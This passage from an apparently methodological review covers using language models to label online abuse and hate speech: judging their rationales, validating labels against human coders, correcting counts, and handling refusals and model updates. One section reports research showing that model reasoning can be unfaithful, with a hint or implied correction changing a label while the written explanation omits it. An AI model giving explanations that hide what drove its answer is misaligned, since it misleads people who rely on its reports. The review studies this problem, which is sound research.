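| With examples | 78% | 0.54 |
| With steps and a corrected case | 86% | 0.71 |
| Two human coders, for comparison | 88% | 0.76 |

The results for the last two prompts differed by only four comments out of 50. The researchers set aside another 387 comments for a final test, but the paper gives no separate scores for them.

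Adding definitions to the prompt often changed the model's reasons without changing its label. One comment called climate policy an excuse for higher taxes. With the shortest prompt, GPT-3.5 labelled it uncivil for insulting politicians and dismissing the scientific consensus. With the definitions, it gave the same label but cited the category of lying, because the comment implied that politicians had a hidden motive. Being wrong about climate science is not a type of incivility, so the second reason follows the codebook more closely, an improvement that comparing the labels alone would not have shown.

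In other rationales, GPT-3.5 misread "pejorative for speech", a category for disparaging how somebody communicates, as meaning a sarcastic tone. It also labelled the question "What is your solution?" uncivil because of insults that appeared only in the prompt's examples. The second error is easy to spot in the rationale, and a team could respond by separating the examples from the comment more clearly.

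Park and colleagues also report cases where GPT-3.5 identified something the coder had missed. In one, the coder had labelled "And around Nancy's wall on Capitol Hill. Make that wall to keep them in" civil, without realising that "Nancy" was the politician Nancy Pelosi. GPT-3.5 identified her, and its rationale was that the comment mocked her and implied hostility towards immigrants. "Uncivil" may be the better label, but the part about immigrants is probably wrong, because a wall around Capitol Hill would more likely keep in politicians.

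The corrected case in the final prompt came from a conversation printed in full in an earlier version of the paper, *Collaborative Human-AI Risk Annotation* (2024). A comment accused a politician of "puffing and boasting" about border security. GPT-3.5 labelled it civil, calling it a legitimate critique. The coder replied that aspersion can be implicit and asked what the model thought. GPT-3.5 then changed the label to uncivil and cited "puffing and boasting" as evidence of disrespect.

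The reminder may have helped the model apply the rule, or it may have signalled that the first answer was wrong. The coder chose this comment because the reference label was uncivil, so the exchange can't show which explanation is right. Asking the same question about comments that are civil under the codebook would help separate them. If GPT-3.5 changed those labels too, it would be responding to the implied correction rather than applying the rule.

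The coder also found GPT-3.5's explanations persuasive enough to change labels several times. Some of these changes were probably corrections. But reading the model's explanation first biases both the coder's label and the reason for it, so experts should record their label, the rule they applied and the words that decided it before they see the explanation.

### Scoring the evidence separately

A rationale usually contains several claims, and an overall rating doesn't show which of them is wrong. The Persian benchmark in *From Triage to Impact* (Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues, 2026) scores each claim separately. For each of 1,200 posts, a model decides whether the post is harmful and names the target, the tactic and the moral values it appeals to. The model also quotes the words that support each of these answers, states the implied message and rates the severity.

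Two Persian-speaking undergraduates did the same for 100 posts. The table compares how closely they agreed with each other to how closely three models agreed with the reference answers on harmful posts. The first three rows measure the overlap between the quoted words, from 0 for none to 1 for identical passages. The last row uses cosine similarity, an automatic estimate of how close two texts are in meaning.

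| Part of the rationale | Two people | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words showing the target | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Words showing the tactic | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Words showing the moral appeal | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Implied message | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The models found evidence for a moral appeal harder to quote than evidence for a target or tactic. People didn't show the same drop.

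On the implied message, all three models appear to do better than people, but the reference answers came from another language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models may phrase implied messages in similar ways, which would raise their scores. When Kalhor and colleagues compared Gemini's answers with human-corrected answers on the 100 posts, the similarity for implied messages was only 0.65. GPT-5.2's implied messages were closer to Gemini's than Gemini's were to the human-corrected ones. These scores therefore don't show that a model understands implied messages better than a person.

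Automatic similarity scores can vary widely with the measure used. In the survey of AI researchers, a model's explanations scored more than 70% similar to the reference on BERTScore, a popular measure, but below 20% on another measure of meaning. BERTScore ranked the models in much the same order as the researchers did but gave them higher scores. It may be good enough for choosing between two prompts, but it can't establish that either produces sound reasons.

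Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, instead used similarity to measure how far the explanations of eight open models diverge. They used software to turn each full response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distances between the models' lists. A model's divergence score is the average of its median distances to each of the other seven.

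Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest divergence under every prompt, and asking for steps increased divergence for all the models. But without expert explanations for comparison, high divergence could mean that a model is wrong or that it alone identified an allusion. The measure also covers the whole response, including any text repeated from the post and any headings copied from the prompt, so some of the divergence may be unrelated to the reasons the model gives.

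Patel and colleagues also compared each model's explanations for posts it labelled antisemitic with those for other posts. With their most detailed prompt, the two sets differed significantly in variety for only three of the eight models. They suggest that this uniformity may reduce bias and invented claims. It may also just reflect a shared template, and the only way to find out would be to check the explanations against the posts.

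Researchers read 260 posts that all eight models had mislabelled in the same way. About a quarter were quotations or news reports, and 28% involved offensive language, tone or stereotypes. The models also flagged some posts in which a misspelling of "likes" had accidentally produced an antisemitic slur.

Some explanations were useful even when the label was wrong. For some of the antisemitic posts that the models missed, the explanation was that more context was needed, and the researchers agreed. The human coders could open links, images and replies, but the models were given only the text.

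### Do reasons improve the labels?

The prompt for which the explanations became more uniform, Guided-CoT, was designed to improve the labels. It leads the model through five steps before it chooses a label. Patel and colleagues tested it on 11,315 tweets from Jikeli and colleagues' collection, 17% of them antisemitic, and then removed one step at a time:

| Step | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|
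| Break the post into parts | Little or no loss, except for one small model |
| Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotations and news reports | Lower scores |
| Decide whether the post promotes antisemitism or raises awareness of it | Lower scores |
| Compare the post with the definition and its examples | Slightly higher scores for most models |
| Judge the author's attitude towards Jews | Lower scores |

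With the full prompt, Llama-3.1-70B reached an F1 of 0.66 for antisemitic tweets, compared with 0.57 when given only the definition and its examples. The general instruction "Let's think step by step" also produced 0.57, so writing out steps was not enough alone. The useful steps directed the model to distinctions it would otherwise miss, such as the one between spreading an antisemitic claim and reporting it.

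The step that explicitly applied the definition was the least useful, perhaps because the prompt already contained the definition. A team could test whether the model needs to write a rationale by adding the three useful distinctions to the codebook and asking only for a label.

With Guided-CoT, Llama-3.1-70B reached an F1 of 0.73 on an earlier version of the collection, which had 6,941 tweets. A GPT-3.5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect antisemitism had scored 0.70 on the same tweets.

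Asking for a reason can also make the labels worse. In *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) asked two Llama models for labels alone and for explanations followed by labels. Explaining first raised the scores on two collections, one of them made up of test sentences written to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors. It lowered them on the *Latent Hatred* tweets, where the hate is often implied. The models may have explained a tweet's literal meaning and then based the label on that.

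Results on the Persian benchmark were also mixed. Eight models rated the severity of harmful posts both directly and after working through the other questions. Five models did better when they worked through the other questions first, and three did worse. GPT-5.2's macro-F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.51, but Grok's fell from 0.58 to 0.51, and o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 0.53 to 0.45.

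Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, rose for all eight models. However, it excluded answers without a valid severity rating, while macro-F1 counted them as errors. If the longer procedure produced more invalid answers on difficult posts, kappa would have improved partly because those answers were excluded. Gemini also followed the same steps to produce the reference ratings, which may have favoured models that used them too.

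A more controlled test comes from Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. Na trained small models to detect harmful requests to chatbots and harmful replies, using 127,465 examples. One version learned to write out its reasoning before the label, and the other learned to give only the label. The training data and the underlying model were the same. Averaged over three training runs, the F1 scores were as follows:

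| Underlying model | Reasoning, then label | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| T5-base | 0.730 | 0.800 |

Reasoning made no difference to the Llama model and made the T5 model worse. The reasoning model that Na used as a benchmark also tended to be either very sure or very unsure that a text was harmful, which makes it harder to limit false alarms strictly without missing much of the harmful material. These were small, specially trained models, and the texts weren't social-media posts, so a prompted GPT-4 might benefit more. But the result casts doubt on the idea that reasoning improves labels in general.

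A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a reason given after the label can't have influenced the label. Huang and colleagues, Green and colleagues, and Ranjit and colleagues all asked for the reason after the label. Matter and colleagues had GPT-4 list a post's most important words before labelling it, so the list could affect the label.

None of these studies switched the order while keeping everything else the same. Such a test would be cheap to run and would show how many labels change and whether they improve. The order may matter less for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before writing their visible answer. Among the open models on the Persian benchmark, reasoning versions did not consistently outperform the ordinary ones.

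### Did the reason produce the label?

Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Even when the model writes its reason before its label, it may already have selected the label and then written a reason to fit. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) is the standard reference on this problem, and Na cites it for the finding that written reasoning is often a justification after the fact. Anthropic researchers raised the same problem for newer systems in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025).

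One common test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause. The coder's question to GPT-3.5 about "puffing and boasting" worked much like such a hint. GPT-3.5 changed its label after the question, but its new explanation mentioned only the words of the comment.

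The results of such tests also depend on who or what decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three automatic methods. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), their estimates of faithfulness on the same 10,276 cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was barely above chance (kappa = 0.06). *Lie to Me* also cites earlier work that found that how much the written reasoning determines the answer varies widely between tasks. Results from mathematics or general knowledge questions therefore can't be transferred to abuse labels.

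Na tested faithfulness on a moderation task. When a trained model wrote its reasoning again from scratch, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. Na takes this as a sign that the model had decided in advance, but the reasoning may still have been necessary. A person who needs written working to solve a sum will also usually get the same answer twice. A stronger test would be to rewrite the reasoning so that it points to the opposite label. If the verdict stayed the same, the reasoning could hardly have produced it.

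Na's other test is more persuasive. Na trained a simple program to read the verdict from the model's internal state just before the model answered, then applied the program to earlier points in the reasoning. It found the same verdict with nearly the same confidence. The model seems to have formed its verdict early, although the reasoning could still have changed it in some cases.

The training data for *HateCOT* show that a good explanation is little evidence of how a model chose its label. GPT-3.5 received posts with human annotators' labels and notes, and had to explain why each label was correct. It could write suitable explanations for labels it had not chosen. A model can also write a suitable explanation for its own label, whatever led it to that label.

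Most of the surveyed AI researchers cared less about whether an explanation gave the actual cause of a model's output than about whether it was useful. When asked what makes a good explanation, 73% wanted it to be coherent with human reasoning and 20% wanted it to be coherent with the model's. That preference makes sense for a moderator deciding on a single post. But a research team also needs to know the actual cause, because it has to predict how the model will label thousands of posts that nobody will read.

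Rationales can still provide evidence about how the model applies the codebook, as they did when Ranjit and colleagues corrected their prompt. Green and colleagues describe a reply that the coders considered a personal attack, but GPT-4's rationale cited the word "liar" as an attack on the comment. GPT-4 may therefore have counted insults to the author as attacks on the content. Its rationale in the "regular revolution" case suggests that it required an explicit target.

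A team can test each of these hypotheses by changing the rule and labelling new posts. If a rule that covers implied targets helps GPT-4 recognise more veiled threats without flagging harmless posts, the rationale pointed to a real problem with the instructions. The new rule has changed only the model's explanations if the rationales mention it but the labels stay the same.

A team can also test a rationale by changing the post. Suppose a model labels "Migrants are vermin" as hate and cites the word "vermin". The team could replace "vermin" with "neighbours" and, separately, "Migrants" with the name of another group the codebook protects. If "vermin" is the cause, the first change should remove the label and the second should not. If the label disappears when only the group changes, the rationale is missing part of the cause, even though an expert might have given the same reason.

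## Checking the labels and correcting the counts

Reading a model's reasons can help a team improve its prompt. Once the prompt is final, the team has to find out how often the labels are right on posts nobody has read, and how far the model's count is from the true count.

### Testing on new posts

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) recommend four steps:

1. Write a codebook and use it as the prompt.
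2. Have the model label 250 texts that people have already labelled, and calculate precision and recall.
3. Read the errors, revise the prompt and run it on the same 250 texts again.
4. Run the final prompt on 1,000 other human-labelled texts, and use those scores to decide whether the model is good enough.

The 250 texts can't serve as the test because the researchers chose the prompt wording that worked best on them, and some of that success is luck. Suppose a team tries ten prompts that are all 80% accurate. On 250 posts, chance typically moves each score by 2.5 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 84%, but on new posts it will fall back to 80%. If the team reads the errors on the test posts and revises the prompt again, it needs a new test sample for the same reason.

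The test posts should be a random sample of the collection the team wants to describe. Trained coders label them without seeing the model's answers. The team then reports precision, recall and the underlying counts for each label, along with the coders' agreement with one another.

A sample of 1,000 can still be too small for a rare label. If 5% of the posts are abusive, the sample contains about 50 abusive posts. A recall of 0.80 on those 50 is compatible with a true recall between about 0.67 and 0.89.

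Pangakis and Wolken tried their procedure with GPT-4 on 27 yes/no tasks from 11 published social science studies. The data were password-protected, so GPT-4 had probably not seen them in training. Median accuracy was 0.85 and median F1 was 0.71, but precision or recall was below 0.5 on nine tasks. Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the 27. Revising the prompts usually brought only small gains.

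Scores also varied within a single dataset. On one collection of political speeches, GPT-4's F1 was 0.81 for one task and 0.26 for another. A good result on one label is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another, and a team has to decide on each label separately.

### Automate, review or keep human coding

GPT-4's yes/no answers about the 560 replies in Green and colleagues' study show how the decision can differ between labels:

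| Label | Precision | Recall | Sensible choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | 0.83 | 0.70 | Automate, if a rough count is enough | GPT-4 flags 23 replies, and the true number is 27 |
| Sending away | 0.47 | 0.98 | Have people review the flagged replies | They read 83 replies instead of 560 and lose only one of the 40 true cases |
| Content attack | 0.17 | 0.74 | Keep human coding | They would have to read 372 replies and would still miss 23 of the 87 true cases |

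The choice also depends on what the labels are for. A platform that removes posts automatically needs much higher precision than a researcher who only wants a count. Human coders can estimate the share of harmful posts by labeling a random sample of the collection.

Reviewers can also concentrate on posts where the model's label changes when it repeats the task. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text at least five times with some randomness. About 85% of the labels were the same every time, and those were more accurate than the rest. Consistent labels can still be wrong, so reviewers need to check a sample of them too.

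A team with 1,000 human labels could also use some of them to train a smaller model. When Pangakis and Wolken fine-tuned BERT on 250 human labels, GPT-4 did better than BERT on 18 of the 27 tasks. With 1,000 labels, BERT did better on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough data.

Training the small model on GPT-4's labels is cheaper, but it also passes on GPT-4's errors. *Supervised Text Classification with LLM-Generated Training Labels* compared the options on 14 tasks and reports these medians:

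| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 |

BERT flagged too many texts when trained on GPT-4's labels and missed more true cases when trained on human labels. A team that trains a small model on GPT-4's labels therefore also has to test that model against human labels.

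### When the error rates can't repair the count

Counts based on the model's labels need correcting even when the labels are judged good enough, because false alarms and misses rarely cancel out. For content attacks, the model flags 372 of the 560 replies (66%), but the true number is 87 (15.5%).

If the team knows the model's error rates, it can try to work backwards. Besides recall, it needs the specificity, which is the share of negative posts that the model correctly leaves unflagged. Here 473 replies are not content attacks, and the model leaves 165 of them unflagged, a specificity of 0.35. The flagged posts are the true cases that the model finds plus its false alarms:

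flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With unrounded figures, this is (0.6643 + 0.3488 − 1) / (0.7356 + 0.3488 − 1) = 0.0131 / 0.0845 = 15.5%. The result matches the true share exactly because all three inputs come from the same replies as that share. In practice, a team would measure recall and specificity on a sample and apply them to a larger collection.

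The correction is sensitive to small errors because its denominator is small. This model would flag 65% of a collection with no content attacks and 74% of one made up entirely of them. The flagged share therefore rises by only about 8 percentage points as the true share goes from 0 to 100%, so an error of one point in the flagged share changes the corrected estimate by about 12 points.

Errors in the specificity do similar damage. With 473 negative replies, chance typically moves the estimated specificity by about 0.02. If the flagged share and recall stay the same, the corrected share changes as follows:

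| Estimated specificity | Corrected share of content attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | −9% |
| 0.35 | 17% |
| 0.37 | 32% |

The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±46 percentage points, allowing for chance errors in both recall and specificity. The 560 human labels alone would give an estimate of 15.5%, with a margin of ±3 points. The correction is therefore useless here, and the team would do better to use the human labels alone.

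The formula works much better when the model separates the two groups well. For replies that announce the writer is leaving, GPT-4's specificity is 0.99 and its recall is 0.70, so the denominator is 0.70. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, slightly smaller than with the human labels alone.

Even then, the formula works only if the error rates from the sample hold in the whole collection. They may not hold on another forum, or for posts about another group. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on HateBench, for example, varied with the identity group a text was about. A correction based on average error rates could therefore create a false difference between two groups, or hide a real one.

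### Correcting with a random sample

A more reliable method is to measure the model's net error directly on posts drawn at random from the collection. Suppose a model flags 3,000 of 10,000 posts as harmful. Trained coders label a random sample of 500 posts and find 90 false alarms and 15 misses. The model overcounts by 75 posts, or 15% of the sample. Subtracting 15 percentage points from the 30% it flagged gives an estimate that 15% of the collection is harmful.

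Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, develop this idea into design-based supervised learning. They first train a statistical model to predict the human label from the language model's label and any other useful information, such as the forum. They split the human-labelled posts into parts so that no post's own label helps to produce its prediction. Each post then receives a corrected value:

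corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being sampled

A post outside the sample keeps its prediction as its value. In the example above, each post had a 5% chance of being sampled, so each sampled post also represents 19 others. If the prediction is the model's label, a false alarm in the sample gets a value of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19, and a miss gets 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.05 = 20. These values make no sense for single posts, but their average over the whole collection is again 15%.

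Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression, for instance to test whether replies to women contain more abuse than replies to men. The estimates are right on average in large samples no matter how biased the model is, provided that the team knows every post's chance of being sampled and no post's chance is zero. This means the team can't pick interesting posts by hand, but it can sample some posts at a higher rate than others. To find more abuse, it could sample 20% of the flagged posts and 2% of the others, as long as it uses those probabilities in the calculation.

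Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, is a similar framework. In its simplest form, it uses the model's labels directly as the predictions, as in the calculation with 10,000 posts.

Neither method can extract information that the model's labels don't contain. Suppose the 560 replies were a random sample from a much larger collection. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference would estimate the share of content attacks with a margin of about 5 points, which is worse than the 3 points from human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning would do about as well as human labels alone. Since 17% of the flagged replies and 12% of the unflagged ones are content attacks, a flag would hardly change its prediction.

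Egami and colleagues tested their method on 17 datasets with Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, and 100 human labels each time. The table gives the typical error in the estimated share of each category, in percentage points:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model's labels alone | Human labels alone | Combined with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate (six categories) | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
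| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

On toxicity and hate, the model added almost nothing to the 100 human labels. On misinformation, where it was more accurate, it helped about as much as 35 extra human labels would have. GPT-4 might save more human labeling for some types of abuse, but the correction would still depend on the human labels being right, so anything the coders all miss would also be missing from the corrected count.

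The correction is still necessary when labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the model's labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### Comparing the model with individual coders

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) describe a different kind of test, for whether the model could replace a human coder, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They compare the model with each member of a group of at least three people, who usually need to label only 50 to 100 items.

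The test leaves out one coder at a time and checks whether that coder or the model agrees better with the others. Suppose Ana, Ben and the model label a post abusive, and Carla labels it harmless. When Carla is left out, the model agrees with both remaining coders and she agrees with neither, so the model wins. When Ana is left out, she and the model both agree with Ben but not Carla, and the tie counts as a win for both.

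For each coder, the test then calculates the share of cases in which the model did at least as well as the coder, and the share in which the coder did at least as well as the model. The model beats a coder if its share is significantly higher than the coder's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled coders and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders after a correction for running several tests.

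Because of this allowance, a model can pass even if it is worse than the people it replaces. Suppose it does at least as well as an expert on 75% of posts, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90%. The gap of 0.15 is smaller than the allowance of 0.2, so with enough posts the model would win the comparison with that expert.

Rare labels are a more serious problem for abuse research. Suppose 5 of 100 posts are abusive, three skilled coders label all 100 correctly, and the model calls every post harmless. The model ties with each coder on 95 posts and loses on five. The gap of 0.05 is well within the allowance, so a model that finds no abuse passes the basic test. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives rare labels more weight, and abuse researchers should use it and also report recall.

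In the experiments, GPT-4o passed the test on six of ten datasets without examples in the prompt. None of the ten datasets was about abuse on social media.

The test also requires enough posts labelled by the same people, which many crowdsourced collections lack. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each post, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the test shows, allowing for chance, that any rise in disagreement (1 minus alpha) is below 10%.

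Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. With chain-of-thought prompts, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. Counting each model's best prompting technique raised this to 95, but picking the best of several results on the same items overstates the models' performance.

No model passed the test on Measuring-Hate-Speech, a dataset of hateful posts. On ConvAbuse, which contains abusive messages to chatbots, agreement among the human coders (alpha) was 0.72. Replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's gave an alpha of 0.73, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.68, a larger drop than the test allows.

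Both tests depend on the quality of the human group. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a program labelling at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2. The Appen crowd workers who labelled the Swiss newspaper comments had an alpha of 0.08, so passing a test against them would mean very little.

A model can also pass against the whole group of raters but fail against part of it. On a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed against all the raters together. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latino raters.

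### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

A model that performs well enough to serve as a coder can still lead researchers to a wrong conclusion, because small errors may be more common in one of the groups they compare. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They use "hacking" to mean that the choice of model, prompt or settings produces a false result, whether or not the researcher intended it.

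They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published datasets, three of them about hate speech, with several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's texts contain more of some label than another's, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Result with human labels | Result with GPT-4o's labels | How often |
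|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Significant difference | 26% |
| Significant difference | No significant difference | 32% |
| Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% |

Averaging the error rates for hypotheses with and without a significant difference gives an overall 31% risk of a wrong conclusion. For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%. Higher accuracy lowered the risk, but some combinations of model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee correct conclusions either.

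For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. This high figure is not very surprising, because 18 models and five prompts give a researcher 90 attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive would occur 99% of the time. GPT-4o's 26% false-positive rate is more worrying, because a sound test should produce false positives only about 5% of the time.

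The error rates are also somewhat uncertain, because a result just below the significance threshold with one set of labels can easily be just above it with another. Errors were most common near the threshold, but Baumann and colleagues also found them where the differences were clear.

Corrections such as design-based supervised learning greatly reduced false positives, but they increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model reduced the overall risk to about 20%, which was better on average than any method that used a model.

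That comparison favours the human labels, though, because Baumann and colleagues drew them from the same labels that defined the right answer, after removing texts on which annotators disagreed. A new team of coders would make some mistakes.

A researcher can limit the problem by choosing the model, prompt and statistical test before looking at the results, and by reporting every combination tried. A finding that holds across several reasonable choices is less likely to be an accident of one of them, but it still needs to be checked against the human sample.

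### Refusals, filters and new versions

Some posts may never get a label because a model trained to avoid harmful content refuses to discuss them, or because a separate filter blocks the request before it reaches the model. Some answers are also unusable because they don't follow the requested format.

Dropping the posts that the model refuses to label can bias the count because refusals are probably most common for the worst abuse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are abusive, and the model refuses to label 30 of those and 5 harmless ones. Even if all its other labels are right, it finds 70 abusive posts among 965, or 7.3% instead of 10%. Counting every refusal as abuse would give 10.5% here, but would greatly overestimate abuse if a filter reacted to slurs in news reports.

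A safer course is to record "no answer" as a separate result and have people label those posts, or a random sample of them if there are too many. The test should count an abusive post with no answer as a miss, or recall will look too high. Design-based supervised learning can treat "no answer" as another model label, so the posts stay in the analysis.

Updates to a model can also distort a study, especially one that measures change over time. Suppose 5% of posts are abusive every month and the model's recall stays at 0.80, but an update lowers its specificity from 0.95 to 0.92. The share of posts flagged as abusive rises from 8.75% to 11.6%, so abuse appears to have grown by about a third.

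Pangakis and Wolken tested whether GPT-4's performance changed over time by running 14 of their tasks in April 2023 and again in November. Its average accuracy rose by only 0.007 and its F1 by 0.022. These averages could hide changes in individual labels, and the test did not cover later versions.

Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. This works only until OpenAI retires that version, after which nobody outside the company can run it to check a published result. Researchers should therefore save the exact version name, the prompt, the settings and every raw answer, including refusals.

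A long project also needs a plan for switching model versions. Before the old version is retired, the team can run both versions on the same human-labelled posts and compare precision and recall for each label. If the new version flags more posts, the team can use it to relabel the earlier months, or correct each period's counts with a random sample from that period. Researchers can download and keep an open model, which avoids forced retirement, but it needs the same tests against human labels.
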